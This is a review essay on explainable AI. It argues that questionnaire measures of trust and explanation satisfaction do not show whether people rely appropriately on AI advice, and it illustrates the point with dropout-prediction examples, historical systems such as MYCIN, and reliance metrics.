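# Trust and Satisfaction as Goals of Explainable AI: Does Reported Trust Track Appropriate Reliance?

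## Automated advice, explanations, trust and reliance

Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods and interfaces that show people why an AI system gave a particular output, or how it works in general. Much of the research studies one arrangement, in which an AI system recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person decides. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, where the person is the judge and can reject the advisor's recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) applies this idea to AI in a review of 22 experiments. Developers often justify explanations by saying that they build trust, and researchers often test them by asking people whether they trust the system and find its explanations satisfying. Trusting a system is different from using its advice well, since a person can trust a system a great deal and follow its wrong advice.

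University software that marks a student as likely to drop out is an everyday example of automated advice. A student-support officer then decides whether to call, offer tutoring or do nothing. Bay (2026) reports in *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* that colleges now use AI to identify when students need help. Wisconsin's education department ran a similar system for schools, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it drew on more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 and gave educators an estimated probability that the pupil would graduate on time, along with a label of low, moderate or high risk.

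Such warnings are harder to use than they look. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) gives an invented example of a system that predicts which students will fail a final exam. It warns about 80 of 1,000 students, and 30 of those 80 fail. Of the other 920, 20 fail. The system is right about 930 students, so its maker can truthfully advertise 93% accuracy, yet only 37.5% of its warnings are right. Users shouldn't believe every warning, but they shouldn't ignore them all either, because the warnings identify 30 of the 50 students who will fail.

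### Who decides, and about whom

Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, call the officer a decision maker and the student a decision subject. The officer wants an explanation to show whether this warning deserves action, while the student may want to know what the university has inferred, whether it is true and how to challenge it. Mansi and colleagues warn that designers tend to gear explanations to the decision maker, and that explanations given to the decision subject may leave out the facts that would help that person object.

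Research on reliance concerns decision makers, since only they can accept or reject the advice. An explanation that helps the officer may not help the student at all.

### Kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built several kinds of explanation into the same loan-approval screen and tried them on 288 people. Their versions carry over easily to the officer's screen:

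- Highlighted features show which facts pushed the prediction up or down, and how far. "Unpaid fees and few credits raised the risk; good grades lowered it."
- Similar past cases set the student beside others in the data. "Of the three former students with the closest records, the system rates two as likely to leave."
- Stated rules give conditions under which the system nearly always makes the same prediction. "If a student has fewer than ten credits and overdue fees, the prediction is dropout."
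- Counterfactuals describe a small change that would have reversed the result. "With six more credits, the prediction would have been completion."
- Confidence figures express how sure the system is about this one case. "Dropout, 68% confident."
- Written reasons, which a language model can now supply, put the case in ordinary prose. "This student passed two courses out of six and has fallen behind on fees, a common pattern before leaving."

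Cau and Spano did not test that last kind. They class confidence as information about the AI, not as an explanation, because it contains no reason. But confidence is relevant to the officer's problem. Kieser and colleagues point out that a teacher deciding about one student needs to know how uncertain the prediction for that student is, and has little use for an average over many students.

The form of an explanation is separate from its content. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) gave people the same information about which features mattered in three forms: coloured highlighting in a table, a bar chart and a paragraph of text. Prose from a language model may likewise reword a calculation, which is the use intended in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025). It may also be a plausible account unrelated to how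 the prediction was made, and the officer cannot tell which by reading it.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from the study of autopilots and industrial control. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. An officer who could look up which students will leave, or who had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, would not need to trust the agent.

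Reliance, which some human-factors papers call dependence, is what a person does with the advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using an older theory by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Trust comes in the middle of that sequence, so other factors can affect whether a person acts on it. An officer may trust the system and still not use it, because forty warnings came in on a day with time for five, or because checking the dashboard takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, since an officer with twenty years in the job may trust the software but trust their own judgement more.

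People can also rely heavily on a system they say they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared explanations written by people with explanations written by an AI. They said they had little trust in the AI but relied on it heavily, because it was easy to access and nobody would know they had asked. They trusted human experts more but avoided them, partly for fear of being judged. Eight students are too few to show how common this is, though their reasons are familiar.

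Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments from 2019 that were both meant to measure trust. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan counted how often people followed the machine's prediction, and found that explanations increased trust. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues gave people a questionnaire, and found that explanations made no difference to trust. Both results could be true of the same users, though they look contradictory, because the first concerns reliance and the second concerns reported trust, meaning what people say about trusting a system.

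### When reliance goes wrong

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave human-factors research its terms for failures of reliance. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

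False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often create them by overlooking how rarely the event they want to detect occurs. In the exam example, only 50 students in 1,000 fail, so even a system that is right 93% of the time produces more false warnings than true ones. An officer who has made a dozen needless calls may stop opening the warnings and then miss the 30 students the system correctly identified.

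When an AI advises on one case at a time, researchers count errors case by case. Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. These definitions don't account for how much harm each error does. If a phone call takes little effort and missing a student does serious harm, an officer who calls all 80 students may be acting sensibly, even though 50 of those calls would count as overreliance.

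Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also consider how specific trust is, meaning whether it attaches to the right part of the system. In the exam example, predictions that a student will pass are right about 98% of the time, while predictions of failure are right 37.5% of the time. An officer who is correctly told that the system is 93% accurate, and applies that figure to the predictions of failure, overtrusts them badly.

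Good calibration does not guarantee appropriate reliance. An officer can know that three in eight warnings are right without knowing which ones. On my reading of the definitions, this is the best argument for explanations. Unlike an accuracy figure for the whole system, an explanation gives the reason for a particular student's warning, and it might reveal that the warning rests on a fee the student has already paid.

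### One step or two

Experiments on AI advice follow one of two procedures, which Spillner and colleagues call workflows. In a one-step workflow, the person sees the case and the AI's advice together. In a two-step workflow, the person records an answer before seeing the advice, then gives a final answer.

A one-step experiment yields an agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the AI's advice. But a person who agrees with the AI might have made the same decision without it. A two-step experiment also records the person's answer before they see the advice, so it yields a switch rate as well. This is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer.

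Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict student dropout with advice from an AI. Their analysis covers 283 people recruited online, none of them specialists in student support. Each person read 15 real student records and predicted whether each student had finished or dropped out, giving a first answer and then a final one. The AI was right on 11 of the 15. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched 42.9% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, either the person or the AI was right in every disagreement. People switched in 48% of the disagreements where the AI was right, so they underrelied on it in about half, and they overrelied by switching in 34% of those where it was wrong. The difference shows that they could tell good advice from bad to some degree.

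Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, roughly what the AI would have scored alone. The pair therefore did not achieve complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone.

Asking people for a first answer may itself change what they do. In the same data, each doubling of the time spent on the first answer was associated with an 18% lower likelihood of switching. Spillner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people grow attached to a choice they have worked on. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with two or more steps. An officer whose dashboard already shows a risk score beside each name is working in one step, so laboratory findings may not fully apply.

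### The assumed chain

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesized in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that good, satisfying explanations let users form a sound mental model, which is their own understanding of how the system works, and that this understanding leads to appropriate trust and good performance. They define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Researchers measure it by asking users how clear, complete and useful the explanation was.

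Evaluations that rest on satisfaction and trust scores assume a shorter chain:

explanation → satisfaction → trust → reliance → better decisions

Trust and satisfaction ratings do not show whether users understand or only feel that they do. A rising trust score also cannot show whether the added trust is appropriate, although *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) states that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified.

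Each link can fail while the others hold. People may not take in the explanation. In an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, 87% of participants missed an instruction that Spillner and colleagues had hidden in the explanation. An explanation can also help people without satisfying them. Participants in Cau and Spano's loan experiment found counterfactuals harder to understand but made more accurate decisions overall with them.

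Satisfaction with an explanation need not raise trust. A clear explanation may show the officer that the system is counting a fee the student has already paid, and the officer should then trust the warning less. Trust may also rise without changing reliance because the officer lacks time. Or it may turn into complacency, which *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes as unquestioned reliance on the automation.

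More reliance on an AI improves decisions only if the extra times people switch to its answer are times when it is right. Even a correct prediction does not ensure a good decision, because people must still choose how to respond to it. Wisconsin's education department, for example, gave schools no guidelines on how to act on its dropout scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did in response.

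## How trust and satisfaction became goals, and how they are measured

### Medical expert systems

Long before today's machine-learning systems, researchers wanted explanations to persuade people to accept computer programs. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which infection a patient probably had and which drugs to give. It was an expert system, which reasons from rules supplied by human specialists.

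MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a 1984 chapter by the program's developers. One of them, Edward Shortliffe, had added a command that displayed the rule MYCIN was working on in programming code. The group realised that the same rule in English would show a doctor why the program was asking a particular question. A later version let the doctor type WHY repeatedly to follow the reasoning up to its main goal, or HOW to follow other branches down.

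By 1984 the developers had five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They considered acceptance and persuasion closely linked. People who see how a system handles several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more willing to trust it on new ones. Doctors are also morally and legally responsible for what they do with the advice, so they must understand it and sometimes need to be persuaded that it is appropriate.

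This kind of persuasion had a safeguard because MYCIN showed doctors a translation of the rule it was actually using. If a doctor found the rule unconvincing, they had found a possible weakness in the advice. A fluent explanation that is unconnected to the calculation doesn't let users check the advice in this way.

A survey later supported the developers' belief that doctors wanted explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Explaining its decisions rated highest, with an average of 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis averaged −0.45. The physicians may still have cared a good deal about ordinary accuracy, since the low-rated demand was for perfection. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave its advice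 dogmatically, however accurate, and that a system should justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive".

The physicians were rating imagined systems, and nearly half of them had never used a computer. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 worked at or near Stanford, and 88 of their colleagues did not return the questionnaire. So the survey measured what a fairly interested group said they would accept, not whether explanations would improve their decisions. Acceptance was still a sensible goal, because even an accurate system can't help patients if doctors refuse to consult it. But this reasoning applies only to accurate systems, since an inaccurate one does more harm the more readily doctors accept it.

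In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. They compared three kinds of explanation: a trace, which lists the steps the system took; a justification, which gives the grounds for a step; and a strategy, which describes the overall plan. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

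Ye and Johnson expected their results to carry over to other fields where decisions require judgement, matter a great deal and are hard to check. A rise in acceptance is hardest to interpret in these fields, because when it is hard to tell whether advice is right, it is also hard to tell whether the auditors should have been convinced by it. Later experiments on appropriate reliance deal with this problem by using cases whose answers the researchers already know.

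### Recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest films, books, products or people to follow. Researchers in that field separated goals that the expert-system developers had run together. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), list seven aims that an explanation can serve:

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system arrives at its suggestions |
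| Scrutability | Give users a way to correct the system |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Lead users to choices that suit them |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try an item or buy it |
| Efficiency | Shorten the time a decision takes |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

Under this definition, any increase in users' confidence in the system counts as a gain in trust, whether or not the system deserves it. Tintarev and Masthoff warn that the aims can conflict, so anyone evaluating an explanation must state which aim they are testing. A persuasive explanation may be ineffective because it leads someone to buy a camera they will regret. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of how the system works once they are shown.

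In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney had already distinguished two goals of explanation in a paper subtitled *Satisfaction vs. Promotion*. Promotion meant getting the user to take the item. Satisfaction meant that the user would be happy with the item afterwards, not with the explanation. In their test, the user rates an item after reading only the explanation, then tries it and rates it again. The closer the two ratings are, the better the explanation. If someone gives a film five stars after reading the explanation and two after watching it, the explanation made the film seem better than they found it.

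Tintarev and Masthoff used this test in studies of films and cameras. They compared standard explanations with personalised ones, which mentioned the features that mattered to each user. They expected personalisation to help people choose. Instead, it made the explanations less effective, although it may have made users more satisfied. Someone who measured only satisfaction could therefore have picked the version that was worse for decisions.

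Tintarev and Masthoff also criticise earlier work for simply asking users whether an explanation had helped. In one study, participants said how far they agreed that "This explanation helps me determine how well I will like this movie." Tintarev and Masthoff call this perceived effectiveness and avoid it because it may overlap with satisfaction. A user who enjoyed reading the explanation may say that it helped without checking whether it did. The same problem affects a questionnaire that researchers later wrote for explainable AI.

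### Trust as a decision to make

One of the field's best-known papers, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), put the question of trust in its title. It introduced LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records what the classifier predicts for each, and fits a simple model to the results. This model approximates the classifier's behaviour around that case and provides a highlighted-features explanation.

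Ribeiro and colleagues treated trust as a decision to act on a prediction or deploy a system. In their experiments, people had to decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between two models, improve an untrustworthy classifier and work out why a classifier should not be trusted. An explanation could therefore succeed by lowering someone's trust in a system.

### The DARPA programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) adopted the more demanding goal in the same year. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), sought techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" a new generation of AI systems. The typical user it described was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items for further investigation and often raises false alarms. The analyst has to discard the false alarms, and an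 explanation that only made the recommendations more convincing would make that harder.

Work on DARPA's explainable AI program began in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes 11 teams that developed explainable systems and another that studied the psychology of explanation. The systems either classified data, such as video, or controlled simulated vehicles and other autonomous agents. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

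DARPA acknowledged from the start that measuring a good explanation was a research problem in itself. Its evaluation framework, as Gunning and Aha set it out, had five headings:

- For user satisfaction, people would rate how clear and how useful the explanation was.
- For the mental model, evaluators would check whether people understood individual decisions and the whole system, knew its strengths and weaknesses, and could predict what it would do.
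- For task performance, they would check whether the explanation improved people's decisions.
- For trust, they would assess "appropriate future use and trust".
- For extra credit, people would find and correct the system's errors.

This is a good list that would catch many of the failures a satisfaction score misses, but some entries are more specific than others. A researcher could collect ratings of clarity right away, while the entry on trust gives a goal without specifying how to measure it.

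The programme's experiments had a sound basic design. Some participants would use a system with explanations and others would use the same system without them, so that any difference would come from the explanations. Others would get partial explanations or an ordinary system that could not explain itself. DARPA also planned three levels of testing: automated checks that teams could run at any time, tests on online workers perhaps once a month, and more intensive human studies once a year. The quick tests were useful for developing a system, but they would be better suited to collecting ratings than to carefully studying when people trust it.

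The programme did not consistently specify that trust should be "appropriate". The word is in the 2016 goal, and three years later Gunning and Aha list appropriate trust among the things that experiments must measure. But their abstract says that the teams are assessing how well explanations improve "user understanding, user trust, and user task performance". Improving user trust could include making someone rightly suspicious of a system, but a team could also claim to have improved it because its trust scores rose.

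The programme ended in 2021, after studies with about 12,700 participants. In a retrospective published that year, David Gunning and three colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. This supports the old belief that people want explanations, but it does not show whether they trust appropriately, because a person can prefer explanations without knowing when to reject the system's advice.

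### What the questionnaires contain

Hoffman and colleagues belonged to the programme's psychology team. Their 2018 paper gives two questionnaires for testing explainable AI, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and a trust scale assembled from older ones. They also reviewed the trust questionnaires then in use, including two published in 2000. One, by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues, is among the most widely used in human-factors research. The other is the Human-Computer Trust scale by Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor.

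| Questionnaire | Items and answers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8 items, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) | "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail." |
| Jian scale | 12 items, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) | "The system is dependable." |
| Human-Computer Trust scale | 25 items in five groups; the original reports do not specify an answer format | "The system performs reliably." |
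| Trust scale recommended for XAI | 8 items, from 1 to 5 | "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." |
| Single rating | 1 item, often from 1 to 7 | "Do you have a feeling of trust in it?" |

Researchers usually add up or average a person's answers. They first need to reverse the answers to items about distrust, so that a higher score always means more trust. Five items in the Jian scale are about distrust, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system."

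Most of the satisfaction scale concerns how an explanation strikes the person reading it, but the last two items concern whether it helps that person assess the system. One is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the system is. The other reads, "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system. Appropriate trust requires that ability, but agreeing with the item shows only that a person believes they have it, since the scale doesn't test whether they do.

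Suppose a lecturer uses the system from the invented exam example, and the explanation screen prominently displays its overall accuracy of 93%. The lecturer may agree strongly that the explanation shows how accurate the system is and when to trust it, and then believe nearly every warning, although most of the warnings are wrong. A researcher could easily test whether the lecturer can tell when to trust the system by showing them some right and wrong warnings and asking which to believe. Tintarev and Masthoff made the same distinction when they chose to measure effectiveness by comparing ratings before and after use.

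The trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues recommend has a more serious problem. One item reads, "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Almost no system for predicting human behaviour meets that standard, and the exam system is wrong about 70 students in every 1,000. A lecturer who knows this should disagree, which will lower their score. Another item is about being wary of the system, so a sensibly wary lecturer will lose points there too. An explanation that revealed the system's weaknesses could therefore lower the score by making the lecturer's trust more accurate. The programme's goal was appropriate trust, but this scale measures only the amount of trust.

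Five of the 25 items in the Human-Computer Trust scale measure what Madsen and Gregor call faith. One is, "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct." In many jobs, unusual advice is what a person should check. Another five items measure personal attachment, including whether users would feel a loss if they could no longer use the system. A designer who tried to raise the total score would be rewarded for encouraging overtrust, even though these may be good questions about how people feel towards software.

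A single rating avoids some of these problems because it lets people interpret the word "trust" for themselves, but two people who both answer 5 may mean different things. It is also quick enough to repeat after every case. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeated measurement because trust shifts as people see a system succeed and fail, whereas the existing scales treat it as a fixed state to record at the end. Repeated ratings can show trust falling after a wrong answer and recovering after a run of right ones, changes that don't appear in a single total.

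Hoffman and colleagues write at length about justified and unjustified trust and the need to detect mistrust. They also recommend measuring performance and users' mental models alongside satisfaction. But they suggest that the most powerful and direct way to evaluate a whole system at work may be to see how easily prospective users adopt it. They cite early medical systems, whose developers found that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. Ease of adoption is a measure of acceptance, which was also the starting point for MYCIN's developers.

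### How sound the scales are

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers often report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and rises as people answer related items more similarly. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale scored 0.86 in its authors' own study, which is high. But people who like an explanation may rate it highly on every item, including the one about knowing when to trust, which would also raise alpha.

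When the scale appeared, there was little evidence that it was valid. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers whether each proposed item was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one item, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. Then eight volunteers from Hoffman's institute, all students or junior researchers, rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. They generally rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some mistakes.

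The sample of eight people is very small, and the printed results contain errors. The average score for good explanations is given as 42.75, but eight items worth up to five points each can total only 40. That average would be possible on the earlier nine-item draft. The reported F value of 0.455 also cannot produce the reported p value of under 0.08. A misplaced decimal point would explain this, because an F value of 4.55 gives about the right p value. Even with these corrections, the study shows only that people prefer a good explanation to an obviously poor one. It does not show how they would rate an explanation that is clear, complete and wrong, which is the case that matters most for overreliance.

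Hoffman and colleagues collected no new data for their trust scale. They argued that it must be reliable because its items resembled those of older scales that had tested well. In 2024, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested it alongside the Jian scale in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, a study in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, either a self-driving car or a chatbot. They found good support for the Hoffman scale and some room for improvement in the Jian scale. This is reassuring evidence that the questions measure trust, but it does not make them a measure of appropriate trust.

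Scharowski's group also found evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, which a person can hold at once. Reversing the Jian scale's distrust items and averaging all the items together can hide such mixed attitudes. For example, a doctor might be extremely confident in a system and also extremely wary of it, perhaps because it is excellent on common diseases and poor on rare ones. The doctor answers 7 to both the confidence and wariness items, but the wariness score becomes 1 after reversal, so the average is 4. A colleague with no strong feelings answers 4 to both and gets the same average, though the doctor's attitude may be better calibrated. Reporting trust and distrust separately would preserve the difference.

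Hoffman and colleagues also complain that the first four items of the Jian scale all seem to cover the same thing, and that it is unclear what integrity would mean in a machine. In 2019 Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues found that answers to the scale skew positive. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system, although comparing two groups who answered the same version may still be informative.

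Researchers regularly adapt the Jian scale, so participants in different studies have often answered different versions. A 2025 review in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society examined these changes. Hoffman and colleagues describe an example from 2009, in which researchers studying a combat identification system replaced "system" with "aid" and added items about whether blue lights indicated soldiers and red lights terrorists. Such changes can make questions clearer, but the original scale's test results may no longer apply, and two studies reporting "trust" on the scale may have measured somewhat different things.

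These weaknesses matter more because many researchers have not also recorded behaviour. A 2019 review in the same society's proceedings covered 44 articles on trust and found that 33 used only subjective measures. Those 33 could not compare how much people said they trusted a system with what the same people did with its advice.

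## How appropriate reliance is measured

Researchers measure appropriate reliance by comparing the AI's advice and the person's decision with the right answer. Most of this work uses the six measures in the table. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed the last two.

| Measure | Formula | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | One-step or two-step |
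| Overreliance | wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | One-step or two-step |
| Underreliance | right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations | One-step or two-step |
| Switch rate | changes to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements | Two-step only |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice | Two-step only |
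| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice | Two-step only |

Agreement and switch rates describe only what people did, so researchers can calculate them without knowing the right answers, which they need for the other four measures.

All six are based on whether a person accepts or rejects the AI's answer. When the answer is a number, researchers can instead use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the AI's figure as a fraction of the initial gap. Suppose an officer puts a student's risk of dropping out at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80%, and settles on 50%. The officer moved 10 of the 40 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25.

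### High agreement, lower accuracy

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 75 of them. Two people use it:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 70 of 75 | 65 of 75 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 70% |
| Underreliance | 7% | 13% |
| Overreliance | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 85% |

With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the case right. User A is therefore right in 75 cases (70 + 5) and User B in 85 (65 + 20). User A agrees with the AI far more often but does no better than the AI would have done alone. User B rejects five more correct recommendations than User A, but also rejects 15 more wrong ones.

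### Why more trust can raise accuracy

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of right recommendations that a person follows, and *b* the share of wrong recommendations that the person follows. Then:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The first term is the share of cases where the person follows correct advice, and the second is the share where the person rejects wrong advice. For User B, this gives 0.75 × 0.867 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.85.

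Now suppose a new explanation makes people trust the AI more, and they follow all its advice more often, right or wrong. Both *a* and *b* rise by the same amount, *d*. The first term grows by p·d and the second shrinks by (1 − p)·d, so:

change in accuracy = (2p − 1)·d

If the AI is 75% accurate and people follow both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 5 points. But they are no better at telling right advice from wrong, because the gap between *a* and *b* hasn't changed. Their accuracy rises because they follow the AI more often and it is usually right. The same increase would leave their accuracy unchanged if the AI were right half the time, and would lower it by 2 points if the AI were right 40% of the time.

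Accuracy can rise even when people get worse at telling good advice from bad. If *a* rises by 5 points and *b* by 10, the accuracy of people advised by a 75% accurate AI still rises by 1.25 points.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same slope for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. With an AI that is 70% accurate, they can expect to be right 50% of the time if they follow half of its recommendations, 58% if they follow 70% of them, and 70% if they follow them all. Their expected accuracy rises as they follow more of the recommendations, but it never exceeds the AI's.

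Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quantity of reliance from its quality. In their hypothetical example, two explanations each raise the accuracy of people using an AI from 50% to 60%. With the first explanation, people follow only 30% of the AI's recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the recommendations they reject are all correct. The two explanations would score the same in an evaluation that measured only accuracy.

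A trust questionnaire has a similar limitation because it yields one score for the whole system. That score may indicate how readily a person follows advice in general, but it cannot show how well they choose which advice to follow, which depends on what they do in each case. Users A and B could both reasonably agree that the system is dependable, since it is right three times in four. A trust score that perfectly predicted agreement with the system would rank User A above User B, even though User B makes fewer mistakes.

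### What the first answer adds

User B's results still don't show how much the AI helped. Here are two ways that User B could have reached the same 85%, assuming that User B never abandons a first answer that the AI agrees with:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 82 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 5 of 15 | 15 of 25 |
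| Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 20 of 22 | 20 of 20 |
| Switch rate | 7 of 37 (19%) | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The AI adds 3 points in the first history and 15 in the second. In both, User B ends up agreeing with five wrong recommendations, which a one-step experiment would count as overreliance. But in the second history, User B had made all five mistakes before seeing the advice, so the advice didn't cause them.

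This is why Schemmer and colleagues want a first answer. Their two ratios leave out every case in which the AI merely confirms what the person already thought. They also use the ratios to work out when a pair will beat the AI. Let *C* be the number of cases in which the person starts wrong and the AI is right, and *W* the number in which the person starts right and the AI is wrong. The pair beats the AI if:

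relative self-reliance × W > (1 − relative AI reliance) × C

The left side counts the AI's mistakes that the person avoids, and the right side counts the correct recommendations that the person rejects. In the second history, these are 20 and 10, so the pair beats the AI by 10 cases. Complementary performance also requires the pair to beat the person alone, so the advice must change more of the person's answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. In the second history, it changes 15 from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

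### An experiment with fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people recruited online and analysed the results of 199. Each person read 16 hotel reviews, judged whether each was genuine or fake, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, highlighted using LIME.

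The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of the ones participants saw. This gave the researchers many cases of wrong advice to study. They told participants nothing specific about the AI's accuracy and gave feedback only on two practice reviews.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
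| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Reported trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Highlighting helped people accept right advice, though the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). It did not help them resist wrong advice, as relative self-reliance fell slightly, by 2.4 points. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people had not simply become more willing to follow the AI, because then relative self-reliance would have fallen significantly. But with a standard error of about 3 points on each figure, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop.

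Advice lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points without highlighting and raised it by about 2.5 points with highlighting, a significant difference. Neither group achieved complementary performance, because people's final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones.

Highlighting changed how people used the AI's correct advice but had no detectable effect on how much they said they trusted the AI. A researcher who evaluated the explanations only with a trust questionnaire would have concluded that they had no effect.

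People who reported more trust were more likely to accept right advice and less likely to resist wrong advice, much as the derivation above assumes. Both associations were small and almost equal in size. With an AI that is right half the time, this shift brings no gain in accuracy. Because the researchers asked about trust after the task, the experiment cannot show that trust caused the behaviour.

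Schemmer and colleagues write that explanations increased people's confidence in their answers, and that this partly accounts for the rise in relative AI reliance. But their table lists a larger increase in confidence for the group without explanations (0.19) than for the group with them (0.06), so this result needs caution.

Like Spillner and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues suspect that people grew attached to their first answers, which would help explain why they accepted so little correct advice. Schoeffer and colleagues avoid this risk by studying one-step decisions, in which people aren't asked for a first answer. As a possible compromise, Schemmer and colleagues propose estimating what someone in a one-step experiment would have answered alone, using a model based on answers from people who worked without AI.

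### Three views of the same decision

Researchers disagree about which decisions count as reliance. Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 experiments into three views. Ten take what they call the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and the right answer. Ten use the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. The other two take the dominance view, set out by Federico Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, which concerns whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

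The views attach different labels to the same events:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
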